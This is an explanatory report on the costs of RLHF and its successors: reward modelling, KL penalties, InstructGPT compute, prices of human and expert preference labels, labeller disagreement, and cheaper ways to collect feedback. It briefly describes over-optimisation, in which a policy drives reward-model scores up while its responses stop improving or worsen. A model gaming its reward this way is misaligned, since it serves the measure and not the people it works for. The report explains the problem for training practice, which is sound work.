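# The cost of feedback and computation in RLHF and its successors

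## How training on preferences works and where its costs arise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency but no particular tendency to answer a question rather than continue it. RLHF is one of the stages after pretraining, together called post-training. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and further training shifts the first model towards answers that score well.

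The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred and fitted a reward to their choices. The program could then learn from this reward, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours. Later versions of the method also use a few judgements to guide a lot of computation.

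Comparisons have a practical advantage over written examples. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's researchers, while building their open chat models, checked 180 human-written answers against their model's own, found the model's often competitive, and moved their annotation effort from writing to comparing.

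### One full cycle

The cycle starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, and train the pretrained model to imitate them. The later stages depend on this one because reinforcement can only increase the frequency of behavior the model already shows some of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes a case in which the reward stayed the same and the important change was that the model became able to produce something worth grading. From this stage on, the literature calls the language model the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response.

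Next, the policy answers each prompt in a set several times. It draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt yields different responses. A labeller then marks which response in a pair is better, and this mark is called a preference label. The label is only a relative judgement, so the preferred response may still be wrong, though less wrong than the other. Lambert notes that models can learn even from such pairs.

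The third step turns the labels into scores. It uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose response a has a score of 2 and response b a score of 1. The difference is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that labellers will prefer a in 73 comparisons out of 100. A difference of 3 would raise the figure to 95, and equal scores would give 50. The reward model, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, starts with poor scores, and training adjusts them to make the actual labels as probable as possible. The loss on each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, which in this example is 0.31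 if the labeller chose a and 1.31 if the labeller chose b. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, a single score has no meaning by itself, and scores of 102 and 101 would fit the labels equally well.

In the last step the policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (in early work usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A response that the policy generates during training is a rollout. The objective has two terms:

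maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model that the policy started from. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's. Training code estimates it from each rollout as the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's. If the policy gives a response ten times the probability that the reference does, the logarithm is 2.3, and the response's reward is reduced by 2.3β.

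The number β therefore sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a known solution of this objective, in which the best possible policy multiplies the reference's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy produces the better one 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 1, 7.4 times as often when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1. A low β means the reward model almost entirely determines which response the policy favors, while a high β keeps the policy close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate and stops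 the policy from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

The formula and the objective have both lasted: *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) still gives them in this form.

### What the cycle took in 2022, and the four bills

InstructGPT is the best-documented early example. To make it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and applied the whole cycle to OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The table gives the size of each stage, with computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second.

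| Stage | Training prompts | Human work | Compute for the 175B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | – | none | 3,640 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | writing demonstrations | 4.9 |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | ranking 4 to 9 responses per prompt | not stated |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | none | 60 |

InstructGPT's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took 1.8% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on this kind of training was more cost-effective than training a larger model, at least for their customers' tasks.

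Four bills recur whenever anyone runs the cycle.

The first cost is human judgements, which InstructGPT's compute figures don't include. The team saved money on them in two ways. Contractors ranked several responses at once, so a single reading produced 6 comparisons from 4 responses, or 36 from 9. The team also paid only one contractor to judge most comparisons, although two contractors agreed on the same pair only about 73% of the time, so many labels would have been different if someone else had made them.

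Then the policy has to generate responses, token by token. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 rollouts, roughly eight for each prompt. The reward model then scores every rollout, and computing the KL term requires running the reference model on each one too. The InstructGPT team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, which saved a lot of computation compared with a 175-billion-parameter one. Training the larger model was also less stable.

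The fourth cost is updating the parameters, which means computing how each one should change and then changing it. This took more computation than the objective alone suggests, because reinforcement learning made the model worse at several standard language tests and the damage had to be countered during training. Raising β a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2.0, did not repair the damage and sharply reduced the reward. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked much better, but it required eight pretraining examples for every rollout.

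Three of the four costs are for computation, and Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides a training budget the same way, into rollouts, policy updates and reward evaluation. The paper shows that model size interacts with all three. A larger policy needs more computation per token, so a fixed budget allows fewer rollouts or fewer updates. Generating text and training the model are also different kinds of work, and *RLHFless* (2026) explains that large runs use specialised engines for generation and separate ones for training, each spread over many processors.

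InstructGPT's 1.8% is a poor guide to how much computation reinforcement learning can make good use of now. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a curve to many small training runs and estimates that the best share of total computation to give reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. These models are tiny, and the shares are extrapolated optima, not records of what any laboratory spends. But the share grows with the budget, which suggests that computing bills will matter more in larger projects.

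### What the successors replace

A successor to RLHF keeps the general plan, in which something judges responses and training shifts the policy towards those judged better, but replaces one of the parts. Its costs depend mostly on which part it replaces.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares responses in place of a human labeller, and the rest of the training process can stay the same. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) traces the idea to Bai and colleagues, who in 2022 had a model produce preference labels from a list of written principles. This reduces spending on wages and adds a smaller computing cost. However, the labels may carry over the biases of the model that made them, a drawback that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists alongside the gain in scale.

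Automatic checks and rubrics replace the learned reward. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on a piece of code, so developers don't need to collect preferences or fit a reward model. Where no such check exists, they can write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have a language model grade the response on each. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend this training to open-ended tasks, though the training then depends heavily on the grader. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference tuning altogether for reasoning and agent work. Preferences are still used where there is no right answer to check against. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives the example of deciding which of two poems is better.

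Direct preference methods replace the reinforcement learning loop. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs as a classification problem, so it needs no separate reward model and doesn't generate responses during training. It still needs a person or a model to label the pairs.

Teams can also save money without changing any of the parts by reusing judgements that others have collected. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, includes an RLHF stage with no new human annotation. It takes prompts from an existing public dataset but does not train on that dataset's preference labels. Instead, an open 8-billion-parameter reward model scores every rollout. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF do something similar, since collecting human data properly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Someone else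 paid for the judgements used in such a recipe, which were made on responses from other models.

### Why the bills are linked

A laboratory cannot pay for one set of judgements and then keep improving the policy just by spending more on computation. Optimisation changes the policy, which then writes responses unlike those in the comparisons used to train the reward model. The reward model's scores are less reliable on these new responses. Past some point, the scores keep rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

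Collecting more comparisons between the starting policy's responses does not solve this, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. No reward model reproduces human judgement exactly, so fitting one always means trading accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others. The model that best fits comparisons between the starting policy's responses generally differs from the one that would best fit comparisons between the current policy's responses, and even an unlimited supply of the old comparisons would lead to the first model.

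The direct remedy is to pay for new judgements. Meta's researchers collected theirs in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, they gathered comparisons on the latest version of the model, because the reward model's accuracy could otherwise fall quickly. They trained five RLHF versions, and *Llama 2* reports that the collection eventually exceeded 1.4 million comparisons. InstructGPT had relied mostly on comparisons of outputs from its supervised models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* now describes repeated collection as normal in production, where preference data and reward models are continually revised.

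Ackermann and colleagues tried to avoid paying for a second round of labels. They kept the original labels and periodically refitted the reward model, giving more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy was more likely to produce. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model instead of people. Not all of this large gain came from the reweighting. The method also updates the reference in the KL term to the latest policy, and in a separate single run that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method. On a chatbot task, the improvement over ordinary RLHF was only about three percentage points. Old labels evidently contain more useful information than one pass extracts, but it's less clear how long they would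 remain useful in a much longer run.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound on the trained policy's error. One term in the bound shrinks as the labelled responses become more similar to the policy's own. That term matters most once the run has enough prompts and rollouts that sampling noise no longer dominates. The analysis does not give a rule for how many labels to buy.

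Fresh responses from the current policy are not always the best ones to label, either. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports DPO experiments in which training a model on its own responses was not always effective, and in which responses from a more distant model could help. The quality and variety of the responses also mattered. The result doesn't carry over directly to RLHF, because DPO has no separate reward model to go out of date, while the reward model in RLHF must score the current policy's responses. In RLHF, each further round of generation and updating tends to take the policy further from the responses that people labelled. A laboratory with a larger computing budget therefore has to buy new judgements sooner, or else raise β and accept a smaller change in the model.

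## What human preference labels cost

The price of a preference label starts with the labeller's time. The basic cost is the time spent reading and checking the responses, multiplied by hourly pay. What a laboratory ends up paying is higher, and a rough formula covers the difference:

price per usable label = (hours per judgement × hourly pay × judgements per pair × supplier's markup) / share of labels kept + fixed costs / number of usable labels

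In a hypothetical case, a labeller who earns $30 an hour spends two minutes reading a pair of responses, which costs $1. If two people judge every pair, the cost rises to $2. A supplier that charges one and a half times what it pays its workers raises it to $3, and if the laboratory discards a quarter of the labels as unreliable, each one it keeps costs $4. Recruiting labellers and writing their instructions are additional fixed costs, which add more per label to a small order than to a large one.

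The reading time depends mostly on how much the annotator has to verify. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a strict protocol for the human-labelled part of a dataset that language models then extended to millions of pairs. Each pair came with its own guideline, and annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots but had to make the final judgement themselves. This presumably makes the labels more reliable, but it also takes longer.

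Buying preference labels can also involve delays and wasted data. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and puts a small one at around $500,000. Buyer and supplier first agree on long instructions that cover many corner cases. The first weeks go mainly on calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard more of those batches than of later ones. Buyers need to book labellers for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. If a team's training code isn't ready when the data arrive, the labels may be out of date by the time it can use them. A team whose model isn't improving has to keep collecting comparisons of responses it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks laboratories have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used in a final model.

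### The price of an ordinary label

Few buyers publish what they pay. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) give the most useful public estimate in *Human or Synthetic?*, which compares human and synthetic data at equal cost. They based it on a 2022 project for which Ganguli and colleagues reported paying crowdworkers at least $60,000. Dividing that by the roughly 39,000 samples in the 2022 paper gives about $1.55 a sample, and dividing by the 45,000 in the public release gives about $1.30.

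That figure covers only the workers' labour, not the rest of the formula. It is based on one project's wages, and Banerjee and colleagues offer it as what someone might plausibly pay to commission similar data, not as what any particular dataset cost. One of the datasets they priced this way consists of existing Reddit posts.

At $1.30 per label, $1,000 buys 769 labels and 100,000 labels cost $130,000. The more than 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 in 2023 would have cost about $1.8 million in labour at that price. Freelance AI trainers in the US earned an average of $31 an hour in early 2026, according to the *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* from Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of this work. At that rate, $1.30 pays for two and a half minutes of work, which is enough to compare two short chatbot answers but not to check a tax calculation.

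### Why laboratories now pay for experts

Much of the early labelling needed no special training. OpenAI was criticised for outsourcing work to Kenyans who earned under $2 an hour to label data that made ChatGPT less toxic (Fortune, 2024). The same article, from August 2024, cites the need for doctors, lawyers and scientists as a reason for rising costs.

Non-experts can judge only what they can see. Two drafts of a contract clause may both read well but differ in whether they would hold up in a dispute. Someone without legal training will probably choose the clearer or longer draft, and a reward model fitted to such choices will learn to score clarity and length. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, reports that training on general grading had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful.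 Programming was the exception because a computer can test whether code works, though such tests don't show whether the code is well designed or safe to maintain.

InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) reported that Mercor was offering experienced financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to audit how a model builds a portfolio, assesses a client's risk tolerance and plans retirement withdrawals. Almost anyone can tell whether such a plan is well laid out, but noticing that it leaves a client short of money at 85 takes some financial knowledge. OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour for a similar project, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Looks to Replace the Drudgery of Junior Bankers’ Workload* (2025). The bankers wrote prompts and built financial models, so experts are often paid to create tasks and reference answers as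 well as to compare responses.

The highest rates are much higher than this. In October 2026 Bloomberg found recruiters advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A year earlier, Bloomberg reported that the supplier Surge AI was offering start-up chief executives and venture capitalists as much as $1,000 an hour, according to Slashdot's summary, *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

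The rates in the table are upper limits. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks suppliers' public listings, gives the median rate advertised on each platform in the four weeks to 4 December 2026. The last column shows what a ten-minute comparison would cost at those rates.

| Field | Lowest platform median, per hour | Highest platform median, per hour | Labour cost of a ten-minute comparison |
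|---|---|---|---|
| Law | $20 | $141 | $3.33 to $23.50 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | $6.17 to $30.00 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | $3.00 to $30.00 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | $5.00 to $18.33 |

The gaps exist partly because the platforms hire in different countries, and an advertised rate doesn't show how many people a supplier hires at that rate. Still, even the lowest figure in the last column is more than twice $1.30.

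At ten minutes each, 10,000 legal comparisons take about 1,667 hours. At $400 an hour, they cost about $667,000, or $67 a label. That is about five times the $130,000 cost of the 100,000 ordinary labels above, for a tenth as many labels. At the platform medians for law, the same comparisons would cost between $33,000 and $235,000. The price of an expert dataset therefore depends heavily on how senior the experts must be, which a laboratory can learn only by checking whether cheaper lawyers' judgements are good enough.

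Expert work can also slow down as models get better. One linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four items a week on a project that required questions the model could not answer well. By late 2025 the model could find the right papers on almost any obscure theory he asked about, and he was lucky to manage one item a week. At constant hourly pay, the price of each accepted item had at least tripled. He was writing questions and grading criteria rather than comparing answers, but comparisons may well slow down too as the remaining errors become harder to spot.

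### Where the money goes

Mercor's accounts give the clearest view of this market. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models. The figures come from a Mercor financial document that The Information obtained in July 2026. 茄子 (2026) summarises The Information's report in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

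Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. That comes to about $410 million over the six months, or $2.3 million a day, compared with the $1.5 million a day that Bloomberg reported in late 2025. A client therefore pays about $1.50 for every dollar that reaches an expert, and the $667,000 of legal work above would cost the client about $1 million. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company was raising money when it forecast margins of 46% for 2027 and 56% by 2030. To reach them, it would have to pay experts a smaller share of revenue or sell more products that need fewer hours of human work, such as the training environments it has begun to offer.

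In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million of new funding in November at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025. *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (Osawa) reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia and wants Chinese model developers as customers.

These revenue figures include more than spending on preference labels. Mercor's contractors also write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, and evaluate finished models. But the figures do show that demand for human judgement kept growing as cheaper substitutes spread, and that wages still make up most of the price.

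### What the labellers report

Laboratories protect their budgets by buying data in batches, but this makes the work unstable. In the usual pattern, according to Dzieza, a laboratory finds that its model is weak at, say, chemistry and orders data from a supplier, which hires chemists. The chemists work until a batch is complete, then wait while the laboratory tests how the data affected the model. The laboratory may then send different instructions that make each task longer. This makes the supplier's quote too low, so the supplier cuts pay or shortens the time allowed.

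Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands had grown, time limits had shrunk and pay had fallen as projects went on. About 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour through Mercor when the project closed early. Mercor then invited them to do the same job for $16. Monitoring software tracked their time to the second, and people who exceeded the target time were sometimes gone from the project the next day. A Mercor spokesperson said that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people expecting a full-time job. Some contractors do well, including a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Futurism cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year.

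These conditions could damage the data in at least two ways. A retail expert told Dzieza that the time she was allowed for each task had dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, had chatbots help her write the task, and used another to make the result sound human. The laboratory was paying for human expertise but received work written partly by chatbots. Other workers read the instructions off the clock or kept working unpaid past the target time. The recorded hours then understate how long careful work takes, and a supplier that bases its next quote on them will set an even tighter target.

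Nobody knows how often this happens. Dzieza's interviews show that it does, but they don't measure the accuracy of the resulting labels. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used set of human preferences trained substantially worse models than another, even after they removed duplicates and restricted the subject matter. So human labels vary a lot in quality, though the experiment can't show whether working conditions contributed to the difference.

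### Why labellers disagree

Paying labellers more for careful work probably makes them agree more often, up to a point. Agreement is usually low. It was 73% among InstructGPT's contractors and 63% for the helpfulness data that Anthropic collected in 2022, a figure that Banerjee and colleagues cite. When two of the paper's authors judged the same 50 comparisons per task, they agreed on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summaries. With only 50 comparisons per task, sampling error alone is more than ten percentage points either way.

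Even these figures flatter the labellers, because two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two labellers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, InstructGPT's 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.23 / 0.5, or 0.46, and Anthropic's 63% gives 0.26. The two authors' kappas were 0.58 for helpfulness and 0.21 for summaries.

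Raw agreement percentages from different tasks are hard to compare because chance agreement varies. When Banerjee and colleagues had two language models judge the helpfulness comparisons, the models agreed 84% of the time, more often than the two people did, yet their kappa was only 0.44. Those figures imply a chance agreement of roughly 71%, which two judges would reach if both favoured the same side and each chose it in about five cases out of six.

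Some disagreement between labellers is error, caused by haste or misread instructions. Some comes from how the comparisons are set up. Both responses in a pair usually come from the same model or close relatives, so they may hardly differ. Lambert shows two ChatGPT responses that were almost identical in content. Some labelling forms also have an even number of options and no way to record a tie, which makes people choose when they have no preference. Other disagreement reflects real differences in preference, as when some people want a short answer and others want a thorough one.

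High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels either. If two labellers both favour the longer answer, their kappa will be high, but a reward model trained on their labels will learn to favour length.

The benefit of paying several labellers to judge the same pair depends on why they disagree. Suppose first that every pair has a right answer and that labellers make independent mistakes. If two labellers agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three would then be right 93% of the time and a vote of five 97%, for three and five times the money. These figures don't show whether spending the same money on labels for new pairs would be better.

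Suppose instead that everybody agrees on 46% of the pairs and that people are evenly split on the rest. This also produces 73% agreement, but a vote among five people on a split pair is no more meaningful than a single label, because five different people might well choose the other response. Kappa is the same in both cases, so a laboratory can't use it to distinguish them. It can do so by having many people judge a small sample of pairs. Independent mistakes would give most pairs a similar, lopsided vote, while real differences of taste would leave some pairs unanimous and others close to even.

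When labellers disagree because their preferences differ, neither side is mistaken, and more labels only measure the split more precisely. If 60% of labellers prefer response a, the Bradley–Terry formula fits a score difference of 0.41. A hundred judgements of that pair, costing $130 at the ordinary price, would estimate the 60% figure to within about ten percentage points. A laboratory can still get a higher kappa by writing an instruction that decides such cases, for instance that the shorter of two correct answers wins. Its labellers will then agree more often, but partly because they are reporting the laboratory's preference instead of their own.

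## Collecting human feedback more cheaply

A laboratory can spend less on human preference labels by getting more comparisons out of each hour annotators spend reading, asking people about only some of the items, or learning from the reactions that users of its products already give.

### Getting more from each session

Labellers spend much of their time reading, so it makes sense to get several comparisons from each response they read. Ranking K responses to one prompt produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so InstructGPT's contractors got 36 comparisons from nine responses. Judging those 36 pairs separately would take 72 readings.

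But the 36 pairs from a ranking hold less information than 36 separate judgements. If a labeller ranks a above b and b above c, then a above c follows without a separate judgement. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, roughly half of what 36 independent either-or answers could carry. The pairs also share errors, since a labeller who misreads one response can get up to eight pairs wrong.

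When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled InstructGPT's pairs into one dataset, this dependence made the reward model overfit within a single pass, because each response appeared in several updates. They then processed all the pairs from each prompt together, which stopped the overfitting and saved computation, since the model had to be run on each response only once.

Choosing the pairs well can save money too, because a comparison with a predictable result teaches very little. If the current ratings give a probability p that people will prefer a to b, then p(1 − p) is a simple measure of how open the result is. It is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 when one response is a nine-to-one favourite, and about 0.01 at 99 to one. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, use this measure in a method called Swiss InfoGain. It borrows from the Swiss system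 in chess, where players meet opponents with similar scores, and it works in rounds:

1. Every item starts with the same rating, so the first pairs are random.
2. Labellers compare the pairs, and each item's rating moves by a step size multiplied by the difference between the actual and the expected result. With a step of 40 points, the winner of an even comparison gains 20, while a favourite with a 90% chance gains only 4 by winning.
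3. The program recalculates p(1 − p) from the new ratings, puts the most open pairs first and drops those with a nearly certain result.
4. The rounds continue until no informative pairs remain.

The test was a simulation without human labellers. Each of 100 items had a hidden true value, and a program drew the result of every comparison at random, with better items more likely to win. Comparing every item with every other takes 4,950 comparisons, and the resulting ratings had a correlation of about 0.96 with the true values. Swiss InfoGain did slightly better with fewer comparisons. The usual approach, which compares random pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results, needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake Swiss InfoGain. From this, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos calculate that Swiss InfoGain needs 86% fewer comparisons. They report that it used about 550 in one experiment and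 just under 2,500 in another, and the 86% is consistent with the larger figure.

The savings would probably be smaller in real labelling. A buyer can prepare random pairs in advance, but Swiss InfoGain needs the results of each round before it can choose the next, which is awkward when labels arrive in weekly deliveries. The simulation also rated a fixed set of items, while a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. And the rule treats all pairs with p close to one half the same, whether the ratings are still rough, in which case another label helps, or people are evenly split between the two responses, in which case it doesn't.

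*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which two responses to compare. The reward model has several output layers that each score a response, and the spread among the scores indicates how much the model still has to learn about that response. A Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model this way, updating both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting model matched one from a conventional run that used 200,000. At $1.30 a label, that would cut the labeling cost from $260,000 to less than $26,000.

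Selection accounts for only part of this gain. The conventional run collected all its comparisons on responses from the starting policy, while the new method always used responses from the current policy. The new method also added a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal, which kept performance from collapsing late in training. A larger reward model fitted to real human choices simulated the labels and also scored the finished policies. Asghari and colleagues also expect a million labels under the new method to match a billion under the conventional one, but that thousandfold gain is an extrapolation.

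*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection directly and found much less benefit. It used an online version of DPO, which labels fresh responses from the current policy during training, to compare random pairs with an active method. The active method first picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then the response pairs that the policy already rates furthest apart in quality. With models of up to 7 billion parameters and AI judges as labellers, it gave little or no improvement in win rate over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help a fragile 2-billion-parameter model, which collapsed in some random-selection runs and lost a lot of accuracy on standard tests.

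Both findings can be right, because Oh and colleagues gave both methods fresh responses, and random sampling from those may already capture most of the benefit. Their selection rule is also an odd way to save labels, because it tends to choose pairs in which the policy already clearly favours one response. A twentyfold delay is hard to justify when a label costs $1.30, but it might be worth accepting for legal comparisons at $67 each if a better rule reduced the number needed.

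### Asking people about only some of the items

Another way to save money is to have a language model label the easy items and people label the rest, but it is hard to know in advance which items are easy. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes HyPER, a router that chooses which items to send to people. The team at the Allen Institute for AI first built MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 comparisons labeled by both crowdworkers and GPT-4. Reward models trained on different mixtures of the two kinds of label score differently on a benchmark called RewardBench. The team fitted a quadratic regression that predicts this score from the make-up of the mixture, such as how many of the items sent to people had long prompts or very similar responses. The router can then predict the scores of many mixtures without training a reward model on each, and pick the mixture with the best predicted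 score.

The best mixture for MultiPref used human labels for about 37% of the items and scored higher than using human labels for all of them. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised a moderate safety concern or made moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests this is because simple items don't need a person and the hardest ones may be as difficult for people as for the model.

The double labelling and trial reward models have to be paid for up front, so the router is worthwhile only if its predictions carry over to new data. Miranda found similar patterns on three other datasets. The benchmark is a bigger concern, because Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results on newer tests. The 37% also reflects GPT-4's abilities in 2024, and a better AI labeller would presumably leave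 less for people to do.

The human share of feedback can fall only so far. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study the simpler problem of estimating a statistic from a mixture of expensive true labels and cheaper comparisons between AI guesses. They prove that without a meaningful share of true labels, the estimate does not converge on the right answer, however many cheap labels there are. Training a reward model is a different task, but cheap labels with a consistent bias cause the same problem there.

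Skywork-Reward-V2 kept a small human-verified set for this reason and used it to guide the labelling of a much larger one. Liu and colleagues took preference pairs from more than 40 published sources. Over eight rounds, people checked some pairs under the strict protocol described earlier, and language models labelled others. The team trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-labelled ones, and used its mistakes to choose what to label next.

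For each human-labelled pair that the reward model got wrong, the program fetched the eight most similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For pairs the model got right, the program fetched fewer as the model's confidence in the right answer rose, from four at 60% to one at 90%. A group of language models labelled the new pairs by pooling their votes. Their prompts included similar pairs that people had already judged, so each human judgement helped both to find the reward model's weak spots and to label new pairs there. These rounds produced about a million pairs.

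The team then extended the process to tens of millions of pairs with no further human work. Pairs were left unchanged if the reward model agreed with their published labels. Otherwise, the language models judged them, again with human-labelled examples in their prompts. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check. The team kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

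An early version of the dataset contained 16 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on just 1.8% of it, about 290,000 pairs, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, on average across six benchmarks. Those pairs were sampled from the whole curated mixture, so the result does not mean that 290,000 human labels would do as well. The curation mattered a lot, since adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model the team had started with. Many published labels also seem to have been reversed, because swapping the preferred and rejected responses in discarded pairs and adding them to the training data raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

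The team also measured what each kind of labelling contributed in the first round. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs recovered about 0.9 points of the difference. In a separate experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. Those with written guidance for each pair added 1.1, and those who followed the full protocol, including search engines and code execution, added 3.2. Hurrying annotators to save money could therefore lose most of the benefit of human labels. These experiments covered only one round and used language models from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between human and machine filtering may well be smaller now.

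### Learning from what users do

Users of a product produce feedback without being asked to label anything. Some of it is deliberate, such as a thumbs-up. The rest is a by-product of ordinary use, such as accepting a suggested line of code, leaving an edit in place, or coming back the next day. This feedback is free, but only a company with a lot of users gets enough of it, and the company has to interpret it.

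Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained on Love reactions, the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages got one, so it takes around 100 million messages to collect the 100,000 reactions in the training set. The reactions clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left one as they said goodbye. A model trained on them learns about the users who react and the situations in which they do. The absence of a heart doesn't distinguish a user who got a correct answer about a tax form and closed the window from one who gave up in annoyance.

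A reaction also provides less information than a preference label. It applies to a single response, so there is no pair to put into the Bradley–Terry formula. Han and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict whether a response would get a heart, and counted every response without one as a negative example, although users had no complaint about most of these. The classifier also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals.

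Users can also rate a response long before they see its effects. A user can click thumbs-up on investment advice within seconds but may not find out for years whether it was good. Continued use is a slower and perhaps better signal, but it's hard to tell which of a hundred responses brought a user back. Han and colleagues found that new users whose share of Love reactions on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. People who already like the chatbot would presumably both leave Love reactions and return, so the correlation doesn't show that earning more of these reactions keeps users.

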